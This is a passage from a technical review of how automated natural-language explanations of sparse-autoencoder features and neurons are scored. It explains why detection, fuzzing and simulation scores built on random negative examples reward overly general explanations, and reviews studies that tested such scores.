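The same paper introduces two scores that do not need the scorer to write answers. Surprisal scoring uses a base model, one trained only to predict text, and measures how much more probable a passage is after the explanation than after the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should increase the probability of activating passages more than that of others. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage has a larger increase than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

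Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, ranks the passages by similarity to the explanation. The score is the chance that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion gave similar scores. They suggest the method for quick experiments.

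A fifth score in the paper, intervention scoring, concerns a feature's effect on the subject model's output instead of the text that activates it.

### Costs and the delphi library

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost at about $588 to $676 per 100,000 features, against $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation, or roughly 5 to 32 times as much.

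In EleutherAI's measurements from July 2024, detection or fuzzing took about 725 prompt tokens and 4.3 seconds for five passages, compared with the 24,000 tokens and 74 seconds mentioned earlier for simulation. The scorer also wrote only 12 output tokens instead of 1,600, because it gives yes-or-no answers. Writing output is the slow part, since a model produces it one token at a time.

Researchers can use the saved compute to run larger tests. A test with 200 passages takes 40 prompts, or about 29,000 prompt tokens, which is slightly more than simulating five passages takes. Most of each prompt is the same instructions and worked examples, so software can store the model's processing of that part and reuse it. A larger test makes the score depend less on which passages were chosen, and it can include passages with weaker activations.

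Their low cost also helped these scores spread. EleutherAI released its pipeline as an open-source library, now called delphi, which Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, call the current standard for labelling features. According to delphi's documentation, the standard command records activations over 10 million tokens, has a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B explain the first 100 features of a layer, and scores the explanations by detection. Users can add fuzzing or a simulation scorer adapted from OpenAI's code. Surprisal and embedding scoring require some extra set-up.

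The library reports a confusion matrix for each scorer, which counts correct acceptances, correct rejections, false alarms and misses. A balanced accuracy of 0.8 could come from an explanation that covers 60% of the activating passages and raises no false alarms, like the narrow "stop" explanation, or from one that covers all of them but also accepts 40% of the non-activating passages. The matrix distinguishes these cases and so shows whether the explanation needs to be broadened or narrowed.

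By default, the library chooses non-activating passages at random. Users can instead have it search for non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. It then also shows some of them to the explainer, so that the explainer is less likely to describe something that both kinds of passage share.

### Agreement with simulation and with people

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 feature explanations from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the explanations.

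| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | – | 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | – |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Of these scores, fuzzing agrees best with simulation, probably because both depend on which tokens are active. Detection, embedding and surprisal scores concern whole passages, and they agree better with one another than with simulation. Embedding and surprisal scores have a correlation of 0.79.

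Fuzzing and detection scores disagree with simulation scores partly because the simulator makes mistakes. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator on a sample of 100 features, simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. The tasks also differ in difficulty. An explanation describing web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, while the simulator had to predict which parts of each link were active.

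The team also collected human ratings, because the scores could all agree with simulation and still be wrong. People rated 81 explanations on a four-point scale, using 700 passages, or about nine per explanation. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores, 0.60 for simulation scores and 0.59 for detection scores. With 81 explanations, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so fuzzing's lead could be due to chance. The ratings suggest that fuzzing and detection scores, which take less compute than simulation scores, track human opinion about as well.

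The paper's account of the ratings, however, does not mention any non-activating passages. If the raters saw only passages that activate the feature, they could not have told when an explanation was too generic. For example, "the word 'stop'" fits every passage that activates the "stop" feature, so it would deserve a top rating from anyone who saw only those passages. The correlations are therefore evidence that the scores reflect recall, but little evidence that they reflect precision.

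In a later study, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) note that the human evaluators in the earlier work did not do exactly the same task as the models. Their own test also showed people non-activating text. People and models both saw five passages with marked tokens, four that activated a feature and one "intruder" that did not, and had to find the intruder. The researchers served as the human evaluators and found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Across 105 features from a small language model, human accuracy correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.48 with detection scores.

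Even this test cannot reveal a generic explanation, because the people judged only whether a feature's passages had a recognisable pattern and never saw an explanation. For the "stop" feature, they would see "stop" marked after "don't" or "won't" in four passages and random words marked in the fifth, and would easily find the intruder. They would do equally well whether the explainer had written "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" or just "the word 'stop'". The high correlation with fuzzing may also come partly from the format, since both tests mark the active tokens in activating passages and random tokens in the rest.

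### How the explainer's examples affect the score

Detection and fuzzing made it practical to compare ways of writing explanations, because researchers could score hundreds of features under each set-up. Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 features and varied, among other things, which activating passages the explainer saw. The median scores were close:

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
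|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling passages from the whole range of activation raised fuzzing and detection scores by a few points, but explanations based on the top passages got higher embedding scores. This may be because those explanations tend to be concise and stay on one topic, which makes them better search queries. All these differences are small compared with the variation between features. For example, with top passages, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83. At a detection score of 0.74, the scorer misjudges about one passage in four.

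Individual features show larger effects, in both directions. For one feature, the explainer was given the most activating passages and wrote that the feature responds to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. This explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When given passages from the whole range of activations, the explainer also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the heroine of a television series, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The second explanation is broader but not generic, because the feature does respond to those words, which the first explanation missed.

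For another feature, the explainer used the top passages to describe the pattern as food and events involving food, often with leftovers. That explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample led the explainer to write instead that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. This describes almost any English text, and it scored close to chance, at 0.57 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. Detection therefore does penalise an explanation broad enough to fit most random passages. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is harder for detection to penalise because few random passages contain that word.

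Median fuzzing scores rose from 0.73 when the explainer saw 10 passages to 0.76 with 40, then fell to 0.75 with 60. Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the explainer raised the score from 0.70 to 0.76, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better, at 0.75. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made little difference. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, step-by-step reasoning led models to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations.

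The advantage of sampling from the whole range depends partly on how researchers build the test. EleutherAI points out that scores should rise when the explainer sees passages from the same distribution as the test passages, and these tests draw equally from every decile. When Paulo and colleagues broke the results down by decile, explanations written from the top passages were better at rejecting non-activating text but lost more accuracy on weak activations. The wider sample would have had no advantage on a test made up only of the most activating passages.

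## Why random test examples let overly general explanations score well

Most automated scores test an explanation on a mix of texts that activate the unit and texts drawn at random. The random texts are meant to expose explanations that are too broad, but they seldom do so for a rare feature, because the texts a broad explanation wrongly covers are usually rare too, and few of them turn up in a random sample. The score then mostly measures recall, which is how many of the activating texts the explanation covers.

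### The "stop" feature in a million texts

Suppose that 1,000 texts in a collection of a million contain the word "stop", and that the "stop" feature is active on 100 of them, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". The numbers are illustrative, but the feature's rarity is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of contexts activate a given SAE feature. Suppose also that the scorer applies every explanation exactly as worded.

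| | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts covered | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Other texts covered | 900 of 999,900 | 0 of 999,900 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.6 |
| Precision | 0.1 | 1 |

The next table shows scores for both explanations on all the text and on a typical detection test with 100 activating texts and 100 random non-activating ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The correlation is between predictions and activations that are each recorded as on or off. The detection test scores are calculated using the average number of false alarms, which is 0.09 for the generic explanation.

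| Score | Texts | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 100 activating, 100 random | 0.9995 | 0.80 |
| F1 | all million | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | all million | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| F1 | 100 activating, 100 random | 0.9996 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | 100 activating, 100 random | 0.999 | 0.65 |

The narrow explanation has much higher F1 and correlation than the generic one when both are scored on all the text, but on the sample the generic one does better on every score and comes close to perfect.

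It is debatable which of these two flawed explanations is better. "The word 'stop'" is more useful for finding every text that might activate the feature, but someone who used it to predict when the feature is active would be wrong nine times out of ten. A score of 0.9995 does not reflect those errors, so the explanation looks as good as the accurate one.

### Why false alarms barely affect balanced accuracy

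Let γ be the share of texts that activate the feature, R the explanation's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of non-activating texts that it covers. Balanced accuracy is then ½(R + 1 − f). Out of all texts, the explanation rightly covers a share γR and wrongly covers a share (1 − γ)f, so its precision is

P = γR / [γR + (1 − γ)f]

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

f = [γ / (1 − γ)] · R(1 − P) / P

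When γ is tiny, f is also tiny unless the precision is extremely low. For "the word 'stop'", f is about 0.0009, which lowers the explanation's score by half that amount, or 0.00045. Missing one activating text lowers the score as much as 9,999 false alarms. An explanation with perfect recall would have to cover about 40% of all text to score as low as the narrow one, and its precision would then be about 1 in 4,000. Outside interpretability, *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020), a paper on evaluating classifiers, also warns that balanced accuracy cannot detect poor precision when one class is much rarer than the other.

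The loss of 0.00045 is an average over many tests. In any one test, there is a 91% chance that none of the 100 random texts contains "stop", in which case the generic explanation scores exactly 1, the same as the accurate one. Real scorers also make mistakes. At a score of 0.74, the median for detection in one of Paulo and colleagues' set-ups, a 200-passage test has a standard error of about 0.03, roughly 70 times that loss. Balanced accuracy ranks the accurate explanation higher on average, but a test of this size has almost no chance of showing the difference.

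The rejection rate in detection is a poor substitute for precision, because a small error in it can mean a huge error in precision. EleutherAI acknowledged in a July 2024 post that detection and fuzzing, like simulation, are biased toward recall, and that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision.

The other scores have the same weakness. The explanation "the word 'stop'" alone is enough to tell nearly all correctly marked passages from randomly marked ones in fuzzing, and to rank activating passages above random ones in surprisal and embedding scoring.

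### Why correlation depends on the choice of texts

EleutherAI and Gao et al. both describe the simulation score as biased toward recall. The table shows that correlation does not always have this bias, since the explanation "the word 'stop'" scores only 0.32 on all the text.

The reason is visible in the formula. For on-off predictions and activations, the Pearson correlation is

r = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

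Divide the numerator and denominator by TN, the number of correct rejections, and let TN grow. The term FP·FN/TN shrinks to 0, and (TN + FP)/TN and (TN + FN)/TN both approach 1. This leaves

r → TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)] = √(precision × recall)

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved this limit and later verified the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Ecologists had noticed the limit earlier, when they wanted a measure of how often two meadow flowers grow together that would not change when they added sites where neither grows, such as swamps and cities.

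For a rare feature in ordinary text, correct rejections far outnumber all other outcomes, so the limit is a good approximation. It weights precision and recall equally, and gives √0.1 ≈ 0.32 for the generic explanation and √0.6 ≈ 0.77 for the narrow one.

The balanced sample keeps all 100 activating texts but only one in 9,999 of the others, which removes nearly all the false alarms. Within the sample, the precision of "the word 'stop'" is therefore 0.999 instead of 0.1. F1 also fails there because the false alarms are missing, so switching to a better formula does not help if the texts stay the same.

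Top-and-random simulation has a similar effect. Suppose the five top excerpts contain three cases of "don't stop" and two of "won't stop", with one active token in each, and treat the predictions as on or off. The narrow explanation still gets a correlation of about 0.77. The generic one rises from 0.32 to 1 unless a stray "stop" appears in the five random excerpts, which has a probability under 0.5%. EleutherAI and Gao and colleagues are right about the score as researchers usually compute it, but the bias comes from the sampling.

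### Rarer features and larger dictionaries

According to Gao and colleagues, the failure gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. The formula for f explains this, because at a given precision and recall, the false-alarm rate shrinks almost in proportion to γ. An explanation with perfect recall and a precision of 0.1 loses 0.045 in balanced accuracy when the feature is active on 1% of texts, but only 0.0045 when it is active on 0.1%.

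Larger dictionaries contain more rare features. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 30% of the features per layer activated no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. In an SAE with 16,000 features for the same model, the share was only about 10%. A larger dictionary could therefore get higher detection scores even if its explanations were no more precise. This is a reason to be careful with the finding that larger dictionaries score higher.

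Testing on more random texts would help, but a test needs about 3,300 of them to have a 95% chance of including even one stray "stop". At the token counts EleutherAI reported, that would take about 480,000 prompt tokens per explanation for detection and 16 million for simulation. Gao and colleagues considered precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used Neuron to Graph, which writes explanations as short token patterns with wildcards. Ordinary code can match these patterns against text, so measuring precision takes little compute. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. However, the method can express only very simple explanations.

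### Testing the scores with known errors

The "stop" example assumes a perfect scorer and uses made-up numbers. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for the same bias in real networks. They first put 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework, NeuronEval. For any unit and explanation, the framework uses one list of the unit's activations on each input (a text, a token or an image) and another of how strongly the explained concept is present in each input. The score is some function of the two lists.

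Existing methods then differ only in the function, the source of the concept list, the size of the inputs, and the dataset. OpenAI's method, for example, uses Pearson correlation as the function, a language model to supply the concept list, single tokens as inputs, and a top-and-random sample as the dataset. The framework also confirms that human ratings based only on highly activating inputs measure recall. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study whose measure could detect both generic and narrow explanations.

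They illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active only on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
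| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. Only IoU scores "pet", the correct explanation, above all the others.

The team turned this idea into two tests. Both start from the correct concept list for a unit, damage it in a known way, and check whether the score falls:

- The Missing Labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a narrow explanation.
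- The Extra Labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a generic explanation.

The result is the percentage of units whose score falls by more than 0.001, after rescaling possible scores to run from 0 to 1. The team tested eight settings, six with image models and two with the output neurons of GPT-2 models, where each neuron corresponds to a particular next token. They also simulated ideal units that match a concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in every test, on average across settings. The table shows the results on real units, with GPT-2 XL in its own column because its neurons are more like the units that interest researchers here.

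| Score | Missing Labels, average | Extra Labels, average | Extra Labels, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 50.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 9.5% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0% |

The surprisal and embedding scores use AUC, the area under the ROC curve. So the measures used for detection, surprisal, embedding and top-and-random simulation all fail the Extra Labels test, while correlation and F1 pass both tests when they use representative data. Top-and-random sampling still fails when Spearman's rank correlation replaces Pearson correlation, detecting the extra labels for only 59.8% of units.

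The average for balanced accuracy covers a wide range of results. Balanced accuracy detected the extra labels for every unit in two settings with bird photographs, where each concept appears in at least 5% of the images, but for fewer than 10% of the units in each of the two GPT-2 models. The simulated units show the effect of rarity directly. The table shows how much each score falls when the explanation covers twice as many inputs as it should.

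| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.478 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.167 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.148 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.147 |
| 0.01% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.146 |

By contrast, when the explanation covers only half of what it should, balanced accuracy falls by 0.25 no matter how rare the unit is. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that poor handling of rare concepts is the main reason scores fail their tests. They also think top-and-random sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for some of OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations.

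The pass rates depend on the choice of 0.001 as the threshold. For the output neurons of one image classifier, balanced accuracy detected the extra labels for 99.8% of units at a threshold of 0.0001, 23% at 0.001, and 4% at 0.01. This fits the calculation for "stop", in which the score moves in the right direction but by too little to matter.

### Choosing among candidate explanations

In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct explanation is known, such as the neuron for one class in an image classifier. They scored every pairing of unit and candidate explanation, and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. On their scale, guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over ten settings, uniform correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80, AUC 0.77, recall 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

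Results depend heavily on whether the candidates include explanations that are too broad. In one setting, the units and candidates were the image classifier's 1,000 classes, and nearly every score was almost perfect. The team then added units and candidates for broader categories, each containing several classes.

| Score | Classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform | 1.00 | 0.94 |
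| F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

This is stronger evidence than the average, because the model and the images stayed the same. A score can be excellent at rejecting wrong explanations and still do badly when the list includes one that is right but too broad, a kind that explainers often write.

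The comparison is somewhat unfair to top-and-random sampling, however, because it used only 50 inputs per unit, 25 highly activating and 25 random, while uniform correlation used the whole dataset. On the GPT-2 models, each candidate is a single token and none is a broader version of another, yet top-and-random correlation reached only 0.67 and 0.77, against 0.99 and 1.00 for uniform correlation. Some of its poor performance must therefore come from the small sample. None of the settings used SAE features, and the team warns that output neurons may differ from the hidden units that researchers want to explain.

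Uniform correlation also had correct labels for every input, an advantage that automated scoring lacks. With a language model as the scorer, labelling a whole dataset for each explanation would be very expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers can still oversample activating inputs if they weight the results to undo the bias. In the "stop" example, each of the 100 random texts would stand for 9,999 texts. The estimated number of false alarms would then be right on average, at 900. But 91% of tests would contain no false alarms, giving "the word 'stop'" an estimated precision of 1, and most of the others would contain one, giving it an estimated precision of 0.01. The weighted estimate is therefore too noisy to use on a single explanation. To get a reliable answer from a small test, researchers need texts on which the explanation is likely to fail, such as hard negatives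 or texts written to fit the explanation.

### What the usual tests do catch

Random texts do lower the scores of explanations broad enough to match ordinary writing, such as the one about prepositions and articles in the previous section. An explanation that matches one random text in ten loses 0.05 in balanced accuracy, and one that matches half of them loses 0.25. But random texts barely lower the scores of explanations that are too broad for the feature yet still narrow compared with text in general, such as "legal language" for a feature that responds to only one clause in rental contracts.

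Larger errors are also easier to detect. In a check on the image classifier, balanced accuracy detected the extra labels for 24% of units when they doubled the concept's coverage and 64% when they tripled it. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings, the detection rate rose from 0% to 65% for balanced accuracy and from 47% to 70% for top-and-random correlation. They call the two sets of results essentially identical because the same scores pass and fail, but the rates are clearly higher with WordNet categories, probably because the next broader category often covers far more than twice as many images. The Extra Labels test may therefore understate how often these scores detect a realistic error, at least for concepts as common as an ImageNet class, which appears in about one image in 1,000.

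Token-level scores also penalize explanations that describe the right passages but not the right tokens. Suppose an explanation describes the "stop" feature as "encouragement to keep going", and the simulator marks every token of the five top excerpts as active. Only 5 of the 320 marked tokens are actually active, so the correlation is about 0.09 even if the simulator marks nothing in the random excerpts. The other tokens in the top excerpts are much better counterexamples than random text because they come from the same passages. They can even show that "the word 'stop'" is too broad an explanation, if an excerpt contains both "bus stop" and "don't stop".

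Fuzzing has some of the same advantage. But an explanation that names the right token and omits the required context will usually pass both tests.

### Why vague explanations are a different problem

An overly general explanation gets a high score because the test lacks the texts on which it fails. A more careful scorer would still give it a high score, since an explanation such as "the word 'stop'" correctly sorts almost every passage in the test. If the explanation is vague, the score also depends on how the scorer interprets it, and the test passages may lead the scorer to the most favourable interpretation.

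A detection scorer sees five passages at once, which can help a vague explanation such as "'stop' used emphatically", from the first section. If two passages contain "stop" and the other three are about gardening, tax and football, the scorer can accept the two closest to the explanation without deciding what counts as emphatic. Seeing the passages together gives it information that the explanation lacks, so the vague explanation may score as well as "the word 'stop'". Hard negatives would lower the generic explanation's score however the scorer interprets it, but their effect on the vague explanation's score would depend on how the scorer interprets "emphatically".

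Simulation gives the scorer less opportunity to compare passages, but a vague explanation can still score well because the correlation ignores scale. An uncertain simulator that predicts 2 for every "stop" and 0 elsewhere gets the same score as a confident one that predicts 8 for every "stop" and 0 elsewhere. Uncertainty lowers the score only when it leads to different predictions for tokens that should get the same one, or to nonzero predictions on the wrong tokens.

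The evidence on whether scorers really fill in vague explanations is indirect, and it is mixed:

- EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores change with the size of the scorer even when the explanation stays the same. Different readings could cause this, but so could differences in ability, and the scores from different models still correlate.
- The vaguer explanations that EleutherAI got from step-by-step reasoning did not score significantly higher. This suggests that vagueness does not earn a higher score, at least when nobody selects for it.
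- The vague candidates for the neuron in Choi and colleagues' example, described earlier, scored close to 0 on simulation. These did not point to any particular token, so a simulator had little to work with.

A more direct test would show the scorer the same passages one at a time and in groups of five. If scores fell more for vague explanations than for precise ones when the scorer saw single passages, the grouping must have been raising the vague explanations' scores.

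### A 2026 score that combines coverage and rejection

More recent scores do not necessarily avoid the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, train SAEs on the average activations of whole spans of text and compare their explanations with those of ordinary SAEs. For each feature, a language model reads the explanation and eight contexts of 128 tokens, four active and four inactive, and selects the ones that should activate the feature. If R is the share of active contexts it selects and S is the share of inactive contexts it leaves out, the score is

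2RS / (R + S)

The team averages this score over 1,000 features. The formula resembles F1 but uses the rejection rate in place of precision. Because it combines recall with the rejection rate, as balanced accuracy does, the score does not depend on how rare the feature is.

The harmonic mean penalizes very unbalanced explanations more than balanced accuracy does. An explanation that matches every context gets 0 instead of 0.5. But if the inactive contexts are random, "the word 'stop'" gets a perfect score in 99.6% of tests, because four random contexts almost never contain the word. The narrow explanation covers 60% of the activating texts and averages about 0.72, so it still ranks below "the word 'stop'", as it does under balanced accuracy.

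Wang and colleagues describe the scoring procedure but don't say how they choose the inactive contexts, and this choice greatly affects the scores. If two of the four contained "stop" in other phrases, the generic explanation would drop to 0.67, slightly below the narrow one's average, and if all four did, it would score 0.

The prompts could also favour broad or vague explanations in two ways. The explainer must summarise "one concise, general pattern" rather than look for a trigger token, which suits features that track topics but discourages the detail needed to distinguish "don't stop" from "stop". The judge sees all eight contexts together, so it can compare them as a detection scorer does.

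## High-scoring explanations checked by new text, interventions and human reading

If random texts rarely expose a generic explanation, some high-scoring explanations should fail on texts chosen to test them. In 2023, Huang and colleagues looked for such failures in a sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose OpenAI explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, 36% of the test strings that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation.

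### New sentences for each kind of error

Huang and colleagues read an explanation as the claim that a neuron is active on every string that fits it and on no others. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron:

- To find false alarms, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. The explanation "color-related words" failed on the word "magenta", for example, because the neuron did not respond to it.
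- To find misses, the team searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fits the explanation.

GPT-3.5 is unreliable on spelling, so the team used ordinary code to judge explanations about spelling. They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When the team paired the same explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0. So the explanations contain information about their neurons, but much less than you would expect from a score of 0.8, probably because of the sampling bias described in the previous section.

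The test is somewhat strict on recall because it counts any activation above zero, while the simulation score mostly reflects a neuron's strongest activations. Weak responses to unrelated text therefore count as misses. The same rule makes the test lenient on precision, since even a faint response counts as a success, so the low precision is the more damaging result.

Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so an explanation that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.8. We can infer little about the rest of the scale from such a narrow range of scores.

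Some explanations were both too broad and too narrow. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron responded to days only after the word "on", and it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" there. Another neuron was explained as responding to small or minor changes, but it responded about as strongly to major ones. Among 100 explanations that missed some of the strings their neuron responded to, the team found at least six in which the neuron responded to opposites like this. In most cases, though, the missed strings formed a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation.

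### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2000 is", GPT-2 XL answers 2001. The researchers record a neuron's activation on this prompt and insert it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score is the share of 256 such prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted.

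The team found no task in which changing a single neuron had this effect, so they changed groups of neurons. They chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, and wrote two tasks for each. They then ranked a layer's neurons in three ways and changed the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%:

- by GPT-4's score for an explanation that mentions the concept;
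- by how selectively the neuron activates on the concept's tokens in the test prompts;
- at random.

Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did modestly better. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better. In the first layer, changing the top 20% of neurons ranked by activations had 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

A model can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, so the weak effect of single neurons is not evidence against the explanations. But the activation ranking shows that each layer contained neurons worth editing, and using OpenAI's explanations to find them would have worked about as well as picking neurons at random.

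### Whether English is too vague

Huang and colleagues conclude that natural language may be the wrong medium for explanations. They ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, and whether "pizza and related food items" means all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". People can resolve such ambiguities by asking each other what they meant, but a user reading a file of 300,000 explanations can't do this. The team considered a restricted form of English but, because readers would need training to interpret it, suggests using an existing formalism such as a programming language instead.

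A formal explanation would have a definite precision and recall. The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues are a step in this direction, but their operator for conceptual categories still relies on words whose boundaries are open to interpretation. Vagueness cannot explain the low precision and recall in the 2023 test. The team had removed the ambiguous sentences, so the explanations were wrong on cases where their meaning was clear.

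### A similar test on newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-4 wrote the explanations of its neurons in 2023, so these figures describe old models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the sentence test to newer models. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads an explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The explanation passes if the unit's highest activation in each sentence is greater, on average, for the first five than for the other five.

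Ordinary explanations, written from activating texts, passed for 86% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only about 57% of SAE features in one set from Gemma-2 2B. This does not mean that the neurons had better explanations, because neurons have some activation on almost any text, so a meaningless explanation would pass about half the time. A meaningless explanation of a rare feature would usually fail, because the feature would be inactive on all ten sentences.

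The test is also much easier to pass than Huang and colleagues' version. The explanation "the word 'stop'" passes if at least one of the five sentences contains "don't stop" or "won't stop". With a precision of 0.1, as in the earlier example, it would pass about 41% of the time, and with a precision of 0.5, 97% of the time. Failing the test is therefore a bad sign, but a generic explanation can still pass. The results show that many explanations of newer models' features still fail on new text, but not whether precision has improved since 2023.

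### A hand audit of 50 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne used EleutherAI's delphi pipeline with Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2 2B. They checked each explanation by hand and wrote their own for comparison. To pass, an explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, withstand attempts to refute it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 automated explanations, 19 (38%) failed.

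| Reason for failure | Features |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, but the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

The researchers count broad and narrow explanations together, so at most 7 of the 50 failed for being too broad under their classification. One of the factual errors also looks generic, since the explainer wrote "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". With a sample of 50, the failure rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be from about 25% to 50%.

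The audit relies on two researchers' judgement, but it is more demanding than human ratings based only on the most activating inputs, because Parkhamchuk and Payne also considered weaker activations and edge cases.

They then built an agent to fix the failures. It could sample texts from the feature's whole activation range, write sentences meant to disprove its current explanation, amplify the feature while the model generated text, and check its scores. The agent fixed some explanations. For example, delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", and the agent found that the feature responds to nouns about television. But the agent's average scores were no better than delphi's, and explanations by human interpretability researchers scored much worse than either.

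| Average over 27 features | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

Either the human explanations were worse, or they were better and the scorer underrated them. One feature supports the second possibility. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%, while the human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The scorer must have misapplied the human explanation, because as worded it accepts every text that delphi's accepts, and the extra phrases are too rare to cause many false alarms in random text.

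Scorers do not always penalise human explanations. When Paulo and colleagues scored human explanations of 100 features, the medians were 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, almost the same as for Llama's explanations. The results may differ because Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts added exceptions and conditions to satisfy the five criteria, and these seem to confuse the scorer.

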